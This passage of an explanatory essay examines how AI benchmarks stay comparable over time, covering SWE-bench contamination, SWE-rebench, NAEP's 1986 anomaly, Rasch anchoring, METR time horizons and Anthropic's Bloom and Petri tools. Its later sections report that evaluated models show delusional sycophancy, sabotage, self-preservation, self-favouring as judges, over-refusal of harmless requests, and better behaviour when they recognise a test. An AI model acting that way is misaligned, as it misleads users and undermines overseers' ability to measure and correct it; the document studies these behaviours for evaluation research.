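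Testers also change their own set-ups. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that in February 2026 it made a major upgrade to its agent program, its computing environment and its limits on how much text a model may process. Models then did significantly better on the same tasks. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, because the others do not work reliably on its machines, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. Epoch AI also cuts off the network and deletes each project's later history, so that models cannot look up the human fix.

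The law that defined the bronze yard also specified the bar's temperature. The main leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified has never set equivalent conditions and accepts any combination of model and agent program. SWE-bench now keeps a separate "Bash Only" leaderboard for comparing the models themselves.

### Wear and exposure

The main difference between a frozen benchmark and a metal bar is that a published task can enter the training data of the next model tested on it, whereas measuring an object with a bar does not change the object. This makes a benchmark harder to maintain.

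Keepers can protect a metre bar from the wear of handling by locking it away, but a coding task is exposed once it is published, even if no one has used it in a test. The fixes in SWE-bench, for example, were on GitHub before the benchmark existed.

The keepers of a metre bar can also correct for wear or dirt if they can measure it, as BIPM does for its metal cylinders, and the same correction applies to everything they compare with that object. No single correction works when models have seen a benchmark's problems in training, because each model gains a different amount, as with GSM8K's leaked problems. Some testers no longer try to protect old tasks and instead collect tasks that appeared after a model's training ended.

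### Collecting tasks by date

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) took problems from the programming contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Thousands of contestants attempt each problem, which helps expose unclear wording. The benchmark left out problems with pictures or several correct answers, as well as those too hard for any current model. It used the websites' own tests where they were available. Otherwise, a language model wrote programs to generate test inputs. Each problem carries its contest date, so a tester can score a model only on problems released after it was trained.

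Comparing scores by problem release date revealed contamination. One DeepSeek model, released in September 2023, solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from that May and almost none from September. GPT-4o's score also fell on LeetCode problems published after its training cutoff. Harder contests are an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no such drop over the same months. The drops were also mostly limited to LeetCode, which suggests that the developers had collected problems from that site in particular.

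To avoid contamination and compare the DeepSeek models fairly with the others, Jain and colleagues had to discard all problems from before September 2023, which left 349 of 511. Each newer model further reduces the number of usable problems, unless new contests add more.

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, applied the same idea to software repair. The team, at the cloud computing company Nebius, automated the whole process:

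1. **Sourcing.** A program matched about 10 million pull requests with the issues they resolved, which gave some 450,000 candidates.
2. **Filtering.** It kept those where the project had accepted the fix, the licence allowed reuse, the fix came with tests, and the changes affected no more than 15 files. About 153,400 remained.
3. **Installation.** A language model read each project's files, wrote instructions for installing it, and revised them if they failed.
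4. **Validation.** The program ran the tests before and after the human fix. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before, every failing test then passed, and no other test broke.

This left 21,336 tasks, about one for every 470 pull requests. The team chose 294 of them for the first leaderboard. It ran every model five times in the same agent program with the same instructions, and marked any result that included tasks older than the model's release.

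Validation shows that a task has a solution, but not that its tests are fair. The team had no reviewers for 21,000 tasks, so it trained a language model to imitate the judgments of OpenAI's 93 developers. On 413 held-out examples, the model agreed with people about whether tests were fair 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common label. On whether the issue was clear, the model scored 79%, compared with 80% for the same baseline. Automation therefore supplied many new tasks, but did little to remove the faults that OpenAI later found in the frozen benchmarks.

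Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on new tasks from March and April 2025. All seven scored lower on the new tasks, which could mean that the old tasks were contaminated or that the new ones had more faults. Comparing two versions of one DeepSeek model is more informative, because faulty tasks should have affected both about equally. The March 2025 release scored higher than the December 2024 release on SWE-bench Verified (39.7% to 35.2%) but slightly lower on the new tasks (21.3% to 21.9%). However, there were only about a hundred new tasks, so chance could explain why the later release did not improve on them.

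New tasks can also end up in training data once they are published. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) published 860 tasks from past rounds, which any developer can collect. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) released 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages specifically for training models. A date filter can keep those tasks out of a later test, but developers can still train models on the format, as they can with templates.

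### A different test each month

Scores from March and September come from different tests. The SWE-rebench leaderboard (2026) shows how much this can matter. The table compares the share of tasks that seven models solved in January and in February 2026. Most of the January figures come from the news site AI-Radar.

| Model | January (48 tasks) | February (57 tasks) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
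| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | +13.6 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | +20.6 |

The same models scored an average of 16 points higher a month later, about as much as the leading score on SWE-bench Verified rose between February and September.

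Some of the increase may have come from an easier set of tasks. When a model solves about half the tasks, replacing 48 of them with 57 others typically moves its score by up to 10 points by chance, and an easier set raises every model's score. But SWE-rebench also changed its rules that month. It removed a worked example from the instructions and a limit of 80 steps per task, which had begun to hold back newer models. For some tasks it also supplied the names of functions that the hidden tests call, a sensible fix for one of the faults OpenAI's audit had found.

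Claude Code runs Claude Opus 4.6 in its own agent program, so removing the step limit and the demonstration should not have affected its score, but easier tasks should have raised it. Its score rose by only 5.5 points, from 52.9% to 58.4%, while the same model's score in SWE-rebench's program rose by 13.6. Much of that larger rise may therefore have come from the new rules. The evidence is thin, because the difference between the two gains amounts to only four or five tasks, and Claude Code sometimes stopped to ask a question instead of submitting a fix.

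Small monthly sets also make rankings unstable. In January SWE-rebench reported that Kimi K2 Thinking "substantially outperforms" Kimi K2.5, but in February Kimi K2.5 was slightly ahead. The leaderboard gives Claude Opus 4.6 an error margin of 0.66 points, but this covers only the variation between five runs on the same tasks. The choice of 57 tasks adds about six points of uncertainty, and only seven points separate the top sixteen entries. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the next round pooled 110 tasks from March, April and part of May. That reduces the uncertainty to four to five points, but the oldest tasks have had longer to leak.

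Even tasks from the previous month can be too old. GPT-5.4 is dated 5 March 2026, so every February task was older than the model. Under SWE-rebench's rule, its result is therefore potentially contaminated, although the model's training data probably ended well before its release.

Fresh tasks are still the better way to judge what a new model can do. Scores on SWE-bench Verified are less comparable over time than one would expect from its fixed list of tasks, because models have learned some of the answers and testers have changed the agent programs. Fresh tasks give a fair comparison between models in the same round, if the round is large enough. To compare models from different rounds, somebody has to rerun the older models.

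SWE-rebench retests only some models on its newly collected tasks. Of the 97 entries on its leaderboard, 63 have no score for February. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retested. It solved 55.1% of the tasks at least once in five attempts in September 2025, and 69.6% in February. Without the retest, anyone who compared a new model's February score with Claude Sonnet 4.5's September score would have mistaken that 14.5-point rise for progress between models.

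Repeating the test is not especially expensive. At SWE-rebench's figure of $1.12 per task, five runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on 57 tasks cost about $320. Access is a more lasting problem, because outsiders cannot run old models on new tasks once companies withdraw them.

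## Keeping one scale while the questions change

School examiners faced this problem long before AI researchers did. They have to replace questions because old ones leak or go out of date, but governments still want to know whether children read better than children did four years ago. Andrew Ho, who researches educational testing at Harvard, describes a paradox in which changing a test makes it a worse measure of progress, but keeping it the same makes it a worse measure of what students are learning now. Examiners usually replace some questions, keep others as anchor items, and use the anchors to put every version's scores on one scale. This method can fail, as in 1986, when the scale for the main US school test was wrong even though the test reused old questions.

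### The reading anomaly of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests national samples of American 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds. Between 1984 and 1986, the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to fall steeply, while those of 13-year-olds rose slightly. NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, said that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that state officials and the publishers of other tests had seen no similar drop.

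NAEP delayed the results and looked for a mistake. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*. Some students had taken the test on the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded, but that did not explain the results either. That left a few changes that had seemed too small to matter. The old reading questions appeared in a different order and alongside different questions, as Zwick (1992) later explained, and students worked under different time pressure. The test also took place 22 days earlier in the school year and included more background questions.

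*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that an outside panel blamed the decline on these changes to the test's design. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores had been too high, because tougher graduation rules may have driven weaker students out of school and raised the average for 17-year-olds. But one member, the Harvard reading expert Jeanne Chall, thought the decline was real and pointed to schools that had moved away from phonics. The panel's chairman replied that curricula do not change that fast.

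The existing data could not settle the argument, because the students and the test had changed together. So in 1988 NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to students in the same year. Any gap between the two versions then had to come from the test:

effect of the new version = 1988 score on the 1986 version − 1988 score on the 1984 version

Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that the steep fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Their revised estimate was a slight decline at all three ages by 1986 and a recovery by 1988. Education Week (1990) reported that 17-year-olds had improved between 1984 and 1988, so a genuine collapse in 1986 would have required an equally sudden recovery. But the researchers admitted that the results were "not fully understood", and NAEP again left 1986 out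 of its published trend.

Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, quotes their advice: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." They also recommended using a new question to measure long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments.

By then NAEP had split into two assessments because of the anomaly. Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that the main assessment could change as teaching changed, while a separate trend assessment kept the same booklets and procedures. When NAEP modernised the trend assessment in 2004, it ran an old-style version alongside the new one, as *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments* describes.

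### How anchor items link two tests

Most linking methods start from a model of how a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty combine. The simplest is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%.

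Predictions depend only on the difference θ − b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change none of them. Each analysis therefore has to choose its own zero, and a common choice is the average ability of the test-takers. Two analyses with different test-takers then have different zeros, as Celsius and Kelvin do, and their numbers are not comparable until somebody finds the shift between them.

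Anchor items supply that shift. Suppose the anchors had an average difficulty of 0.20 in the old analysis and have −0.10 in the new one. They look easier because the new group is stronger and the new zero therefore sits higher. The shift is

0.20 − (−0.10) = 0.30

so the tester adds 0.30 to every new ability. A model that scores 0.50 in the new analysis is at 0.80 on the old scale. The tester adds the same 0.30 to the difficulty of every new question, and those questions can then serve as anchors for the next version. Applied to a coding test that collects new tasks each month, this could separate an easier month from better models.

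The calculation assumes that the anchors have not changed in difficulty relative to the other questions. Individual anchors always shift a little, but averaging reduces the resulting error. If their shifts scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of ten anchors is uncertain by 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.16, and the average of a hundred by 0.05.

Averaging does not help if the anchors change in the same direction. Suppose that two of ten anchors leak and become easier by 1.5 for the new models. The anchors' new average falls from −0.10 to −0.40, so the tester adds 0.60 instead of 0.30 and rates every new model 0.30 too high. A model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly would be estimated to have a 57% chance. The order of the new models may still look reasonable, but their progress since the last version is overstated by the same 0.30.

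An anchor can also become easier without any leak. Kolen describes Zwick's example of a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news rather than because students knew more science.

The Rasch model also assumes that a question is equally hard wherever it appears. NAEP's *Context Effects* warns that this is never quite true, and cites the 1986 anomaly as proof that changes in context and time pressure can affect scores more than a small real change in ability does. For an AI model, the context includes the prompt and the agent program, so an anchor question has to keep the same prompt and agent program as well as the same wording.

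### Choosing questions to suit the model

AI researchers have taken up these methods mostly to save money. A question that a model is almost certain to get right gives very little information about the model's ability. In the Rasch model, the information from one answer is P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 99%, so one well-matched question gives about as much information as 25 very easy ones.

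Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) built a test on this principle in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They used the published answers of 102 language models on six existing benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, to estimate each question's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Every model starts with the same question. After each answer, the test re-estimates the model's ability and picks the remaining question that would be most informative at that level.

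They tried it on six other models, using 61 to 94 copies of each, saved at successive stages of training. A good test should show steady improvement from each copy to the next and predict how the models rank on a different benchmark for the same skill. The table gives the results with 50 questions per benchmark. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Error in predicted rank | Jumpiness between copies |
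|---|---|---|
| Random questions, percentage correct | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Random questions, ability estimate | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Chosen questions, ability estimate | 8.8 | 6.5 |

More than half of the improvement in prediction comes from scoring by ability, and most of the reduction in noise comes from choosing the questions. The advantage shrinks as the test gets longer. With 500 questions, the error in predicted rank was 8.3, compared with 9.1 for random questions scored in the ordinary way.

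The method also avoids faulty questions, which have low discrimination because strong models miss them about as often as weak ones do. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 known labelling errors on average, compared with 0.01 in a set chosen by the method.

Fluid Benchmarking still draws its questions from a frozen set, though it selects them more cleverly. GSM8K is one of its six sources, and many models had probably memorised parts of it. If some of the 102 models had already seen a question, its estimated difficulty partly reflects that exposure. The scale also has an upper limit, because all the questions that none of the 102 models solved receive the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model would quickly reach questions that the test cannot rank by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the difficulties regularly with results from newer models. Each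 update then has to be linked to the previous one.

### A scale built from nine models

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proposes Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a test that can grow when a model falls beyond the end of its scale. It covers four kinds of behaviour, each with its own scale: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following instructions with many constraints, and sticking to the truth when a user pushes back.

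To set the scales, they ran nine openly available models 40 times on each of many candidate items. They kept an item if at least one of the nine passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 183 to 416 anchor items per scale. They then used the Rasch model to estimate each item's difficulty, with the average ability of the nine models set at zero.

A new model first answers items from this bank. If its ability falls outside the range of the nine original models, a search program writes harder or easier items by combining simple requests with complications, such as a role-play or a limit on length. The program keeps the items that the new model passes about half the time. The original models then attempt these items too, and their known abilities fix the difficulty of each item on the old scale.

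To check how much the scale depends on their choice of nine models, Wang and colleagues removed one model at a time and recalculated. The items stayed in nearly the same order (the rank correlation was never below 0.978), and no model's ability moved by more than 0.08. Item difficulties moved further, typically by about 0.1, and one in twenty moved by at least 0.34 to 0.52, depending on the scale. These shifts were about three times as large as chance would produce if the Rasch model were exactly right. An item's difficulty therefore depends somewhat on which models answer it, though the effect largely averages out over hundreds of items.

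The harder trial used five models from families not represented among the original nine. Seven of the resulting 20 ability estimates fell outside the range of the original models. The most extreme was for a small model, Falcon-H1R-7B, on refusing harmful requests. The original models ranged from −0.76 to 1.05 on this ability, while Falcon scored 4.91 on a short adaptive test and 3.60 on the whole anchor set. With about 50 new items added, the two estimates dropped to 3.12 and 3.28.

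The extension helped, but there is still little evidence for the upper end of the scale. An item that Falcon passes half the time has a difficulty of about 3.3. By the Rasch formula, the best of the nine original models would pass it about four times in 40 attempts, and the weakest less than once. The stated standard errors, 0.02 to 0.05, also understate the uncertainty. On resisting pressure from users, the model Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 2.96 or 2.35 after the extension, depending on which anchors the calculation used.

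### METR's revision of its task suite

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled professionals. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each AI model, METR fits a curve of the same general shape as the Rasch curve, with the logarithm of human time in place of b. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's "time horizon" as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. In principle, a new task needs no anchors, because anyone can place it on the scale by timing people.

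In January 2026, METR (2026) tested this when it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, leaving only 102 of the originals unchanged. It also changed the software it used to run the tasks. METR then re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, which allows a direct comparison of the old and new suites, like NAEP's 1988 experiment. The table shows seven of those models.

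| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new suite, the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, so METR could not correct for the change with a single number like the 0.30 above. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the later GPT-4 on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. The estimated doubling time for horizons from 2023 onwards also fell, from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one.

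METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random noise between runs. The new software mattered less, although switching to it lowered GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. Nearly all the new estimates lie within the old margins of error, but this is only limited reassurance because, as METR points out, those margins are for an entirely new set of tasks, and these two sets overlap heavily. METR concludes that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which is natural when tasks are added without a rigid selection rule.

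The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks with 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may help to explain why the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions moved so much. They are at the edge of the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in success rate means a large change in minutes.

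The human times are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for people who had tried a task and failed, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A change in the mix of tasks affects the growth rate, but an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor doesn't affect it.

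By early 2026 the suite was running out of tasks that the best models could not do, which made the results more sensitive to small choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Whether anchors can survive training

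NAEP can reuse a booklet for decades because each nine-year-old takes it once and does not pass the questions on to later test-takers. An AI company that receives a question can store it and train every later model on it. Trying out a question in two assessments before relying on it, as advised, increases this risk because each trial is another chance for the question to leak. METR asks the companies that host open models to keep no record of its private tasks, but it has to trust them to comply.

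Testers can often catch a leak that affects only some of the anchors. If eight anchors have become easier by 0.30 and two by 1.80, the tester can identify the two and drop them. Testers may also detect a single contaminated model from an improbable score. A model with ability 0 should pass an item of difficulty 2 about 12% of the time, so it has less than a two-in-a-million chance of passing eight out of ten such items. But if all the anchors leak equally, their difficulties relative to one another stay the same, and testers see nothing wrong. For the same reason, comparing the metre bars with one another could not reveal a shrinkage they all shared.

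Dynamic Boundary Evaluation points to a better safeguard, anchoring the scale with models instead of questions. A downloaded model is a fixed file, so leaked questions cannot change its abilities. Testers can run the old models on new questions and use the models' known abilities to calculate how difficult the questions are. NAEP could never do this with students, because the nine-year-olds of 1984 were thirteen by 1988 and their abilities had changed.

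Old models used as anchors must be strong enough to pass some of the new questions, but companies eventually withdraw the best commercial models, and open models tend to be weaker. Withdrawal was one of the reasons METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models. Different questions may also be hard for newer models. If a company trains its models heavily on spreadsheets, spreadsheet questions become easier for them than the old models' results would suggest, just as the acid rain question became easier for students. So the anchor models need regular replacement too, with each new one tested alongside the old one before it takes over. This is slow, but a leak cannot spoil it, and it is a sounder basis than any list of questions that companies have already seen.

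### One ability or several

Measuring a model's ability with one number assumes that questions that are harder for one model are harder for all of them. Hofmann and colleagues tried a single scale for their six benchmarks and got worse results than with a separate scale for each. More complicated statistical models that measured several abilities at once also did worse.

An overall figure would conceal some of what Wang and colleagues found. The table gives the abilities of their five new models, estimated from all the anchor items before any extension.

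| Model | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless ones | Following constraints | Resisting pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 0.30 | −0.54 | 0.56 | 1.43 |
| Phi-4 | 2.19 | −0.25 | −0.83 | 1.35 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 1.78 | −1.18 | 0.37 | 3.13 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 3.60 | −2.20 | 1.38 | 2.47 |

Falcon is the best of the five at refusing harmful requests and the worst at answering harmless ones, probably because it refuses too readily. The average of its two scores is 0.70, close to Olmo's 0.74, although the two models behave noticeably differently in use.

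Even within one field, a single number can hide large differences in a model's success on tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, although its horizon of a little over two hours suggests something closer to an even chance on each. Human time may be a poor guide to difficulty, or GPT-5 may have particular strengths. Only a comparison with other models' failures could distinguish these explanations.

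Contamination also behaves like a second ability, because a model that has seen the anchor items does better on them but not on other items. On a scale with one number per model, that advantage inevitably appears as general skill.

Several narrow scales, each with its own anchors, are therefore safer than one broad scale, though they take more work to maintain and give no overall winner. They also don't show how far apart two models really are. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals. The Rasch scale has them only in the technical sense that equal steps multiply the odds of success by the same factor.

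METR has since widened what it measures. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new set of tasks, including much longer ones and some that call for judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models kept improving quickly at work that a program can check. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful.

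## Tests written and run by AI models

An AI model can test whether a chatbot will encourage a user's delusions, which templates cannot do. It can invent a deluded user, play that user in a conversation, and grade the chatbot's responses. In December 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released free software that automates this process. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software works and how far the researchers trust it.

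A Bloom test is a configuration file with no list of items, which makes it an unusually pure procedural standard. But AI models have to carry out the procedure, and swapping one model for another can change the results far more than repeating the test does.

### From a configuration file to a score

The file describes one behaviour, names the models that will run the test, and sets details such as the number and length of the conversations. It can also include example conversations. One of Anthropic's files covers "delusional sycophancy", which means going along with a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of bringing the user back to reality. Bloom then works through four stages:

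1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and any examples, and writes a fuller account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account.
2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, such as a user who believes in a telepathic link with a pet. Each scenario specifies the user, the setting and the instructions for the model under test.
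3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user, and also any software tools that the scenario calls for. It talks to the model under test until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. Another model then writes a report on the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. For most of the behaviours Anthropic tests, a lower rate is better.

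### Why each run is different

Bloom's developers call the configuration file a "seed". It sets the subject the models write about, but their wording is partly random, so it does not fix the questions as the seed of a template test does. One run may include the telepathic pet, while the next may have a user who receives secret messages from the television.

The conversations diverge further during rollout, because the generator model bases its next message on the reply from the model under test. The simulated user may argue back if that model gently questions the telepathy, or ask what the pet is thinking if the model plays along. Two models that start from the same scenario can therefore get different questions by their second reply.

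Testers could once reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed this setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and its recent models had already stopped accepting changes to it. Even without random word choice, different answers from the models under test would lead to different conversations.

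Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish the configuration file with every result. Other people can then produce their own realisations of the test.

### How well repeated runs agree

The main evidence comes from tests of 16 models for four behaviours: delusional sycophancy, sabotage under instruction, self-preservation, and favouring themselves when acting as judges. For each model and behaviour, Gupta and colleagues generated three separate suites of 100 conversations, 19,200 in all. They report that the elicitation rate generally varied little between suites.

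The differences between models were often much larger. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of zero for both sycophancy and sabotage, while DeepSeek V3's rates for the four behaviours ranged from 70% to 91%. Three suites are enough to tell those two models apart. They are less useful for ranking models with similar rates, because chance typically moves a rate near 50% by about five points in a suite of 100, or three points in the average of three suites. Most of the GPT models favoured themselves at rates between 53% and 61%, a spread that chance could largely explain.

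Bloom's rates could be stable even if it consistently missed the behaviour, so the team tested it on ordinary Claude models that they had instructed to behave oddly in one of ten ways, such as flattering users or defending the moral worth of inanimate objects. The models that conducted and judged the conversations could not see these instructions. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten oddities. For example, the rate of defending objects was about 70% for the altered model and near zero for the ordinary one. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much as the altered one.

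This was a fairly easy test because the secret instructions used the same description of the behaviour as Bloom's configuration file, so the altered models showed exactly the behaviour Bloom was testing for. The result shows that Bloom can detect a large difference, but a developer is more likely to need to know whether a new model is slightly more sycophantic than the last.

The team checked the judge model separately by scoring 40 conversations by hand and comparing the scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. GPT-5's correlation was only 0.47. The developers had refined the judging instructions by correcting the Claude models' mistakes, which probably raised those models' correlations.

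With 40 conversations, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.92. A rank correlation also doesn't measure how strict a judge is. If a judge gave every conversation one point more than a human would, the rankings would match perfectly, but every conversation a human scored 6 would get a 7 and count towards the elicitation rate. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by showing that Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with people on conversations with very high or very low scores.

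### What changes when the models change

Opus 4.1 filled every role in the 19,200 conversations except that of the model under test. The small variation between suites therefore shows good repeatability with Opus 4.1 in those roles. It cannot show reproducibility, because the generator and judge stayed the same throughout the experiment. If Opus 4.1 never generates a certain kind of scenario, that scenario will be missing from all three suites, and their rates will agree just as well. In terms of the variance formula for template tests, more conversations reduce only the item part of the error.

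Gupta and colleagues did change the models in smaller experiments, and the results moved at every stage they tried.

For ideation, four models each wrote 100 questions to test for political bias. Almost all of GPT-5's questions were neutral. Grok 4 wrote the most with a Democratic slant, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. Claude and Grok tended to ask for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi tended to ask about policy. Letting a model search the web also made its questions mostly neutral. A chatbot that stays balanced on neutral questions may not do so on loaded ones, so each model's questions would have tested something slightly different.

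The choice of rollout model made a bigger difference to the scores. Four models conducted conversations from identical scenarios, and Opus 4.1 judged them all. One of the altered models had instructions to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. On the ten-point scale, it scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 played the user, but about 6 points higher with each of the other three. A laboratory that had used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the altered model was nearly normal, and repeating the test with GPT-5 might well have led to the same mistake. The team found GPT-5 especially good at simulating technical work such as coding, so it was not simply a worse generator.

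Judges differed in consistency as well as accuracy. When they scored the same conversation five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5 often did.

Even the evaluating model's reasoning effort affected how four Claude models ranked for favouring themselves. The team measured agreement between set-ups with a statistic that is 1 when every set-up gives the same order. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied the evaluator's reasoning effort. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias in nearly every set-up, so its position is fairly secure, but the order of the other three models is uncertain.

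The best evidence for reproducibility comes from the same behaviour. Anthropic had already measured it by another method before Sonnet 4.5's release, and Bloom ranked the four models in the same order. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24. But Bloom used example conversations modelled on the earlier test, and both tests came from Anthropic, so the comparison favoured agreement.

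Petri, a related Anthropic tool, relies less on a single model. It explores many behaviours at once to discover problems, while Bloom measures how common a known problem is. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two generator models each conducted 181 scenarios with every model under test, and three judge models from three companies scored every conversation. This reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, much as metrologists require two kinds of experiment for the kilogram. Anthropic still treats the scores as meaningful mainly relative to each other, because their absolute values depend on how many scenarios could bring out each behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

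Petri's developers also rewrote scenarios to make them more realistic, since many models recognise a test and may behave better during one. The rewriting and a filter for implausible behaviour by the generator together cut signs of this awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. But the rewriting also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they overlooked temptations that had become too subtle. In Bloom, three of the newest Claude models and Grok 4 also repeatedly remarked that they were in a test, so some of their elicitation rates may be misleadingly low.

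### Retired models

The published Bloom results are already difficult to repeat exactly. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 from its own service on 5 August 2026, less than eight months after Bloom's release. It retired Sonnet 4.5, the second-best judge, on 30 November. It has also retired Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, which served as the ordinary and altered versions in the ten-oddity experiment. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 for most users on 11 December 2026.

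Amazon's cloud service still offers Opus 4.1 as a "legacy" model, and AWS's *Claude Opus 4.1* gives 8 January 2027 as the end date. After that, outsiders who run the old configuration files will have to use a different generator and judge. If a new model then scores lower than an old one did in 2025, they will not know how much of the difference comes from the change of evaluator.

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models deprives researchers of ones they need for comparisons. It has promised to preserve the retired models' files and hopes to make them available again. It gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which is enough time for a tester to run the old and new evaluators side by side. The tester can also save the old conversations and have the new evaluator score them again.

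An evaluator that anyone can download and keep would be a more permanent solution. GPT-OSS-120B was the only such model among the 11 judges in the Bloom study, and its rank correlation with the human scores was the lowest, at 0.23. A newer open model, or one with judging instructions written for it, might do much better.

### Faulty questions and uneven difficulty

Generator models also write questions with right and wrong answers, and some of these questions are flawed. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had several models write 16,669 test questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and the understanding of other people's thoughts. Automatic checks, a panel of models that attempted the questions, and a judge model screened them for ambiguous wording, wrong answers and broken rules, and rejected 1,776, or about 11%.

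Across the six models that wrote tests in every subject, the rejection rate ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen model. These figures depend partly on AI models' judgments, so the real rates could be higher or lower.

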